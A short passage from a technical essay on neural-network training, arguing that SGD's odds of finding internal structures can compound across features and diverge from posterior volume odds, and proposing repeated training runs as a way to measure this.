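Shifts can also compound inside a network. If a structure has ten features and SGD is half as likely as the posterior to find each one, SGD is about 1/1,000 as likely to find all ten. If a structure requires many features at once, as a large parity does, SGD may not find it in any feasible time, however high its volume odds.

Nobody appears to have measured such odds for internal structure. Mingard and colleagues classified networks by their outputs, and estimates of λ leave out the constant in the volume formula. Hennick and De Baerdemacker's comparison of solution clusters came closest, but it used very small networks and a fitted temperature.

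The SGD side of the comparison would be easier to measure. If researchers trained 3,000 small networks and every one had the structure, they could be about 95% confident that SGD produces it at least 99.9% of the time. They could then predict the next run without using volume. Volume odds would be most useful for networks that are too expensive to train more than once, but the accessibility factor is also hardest to estimate for those networks.
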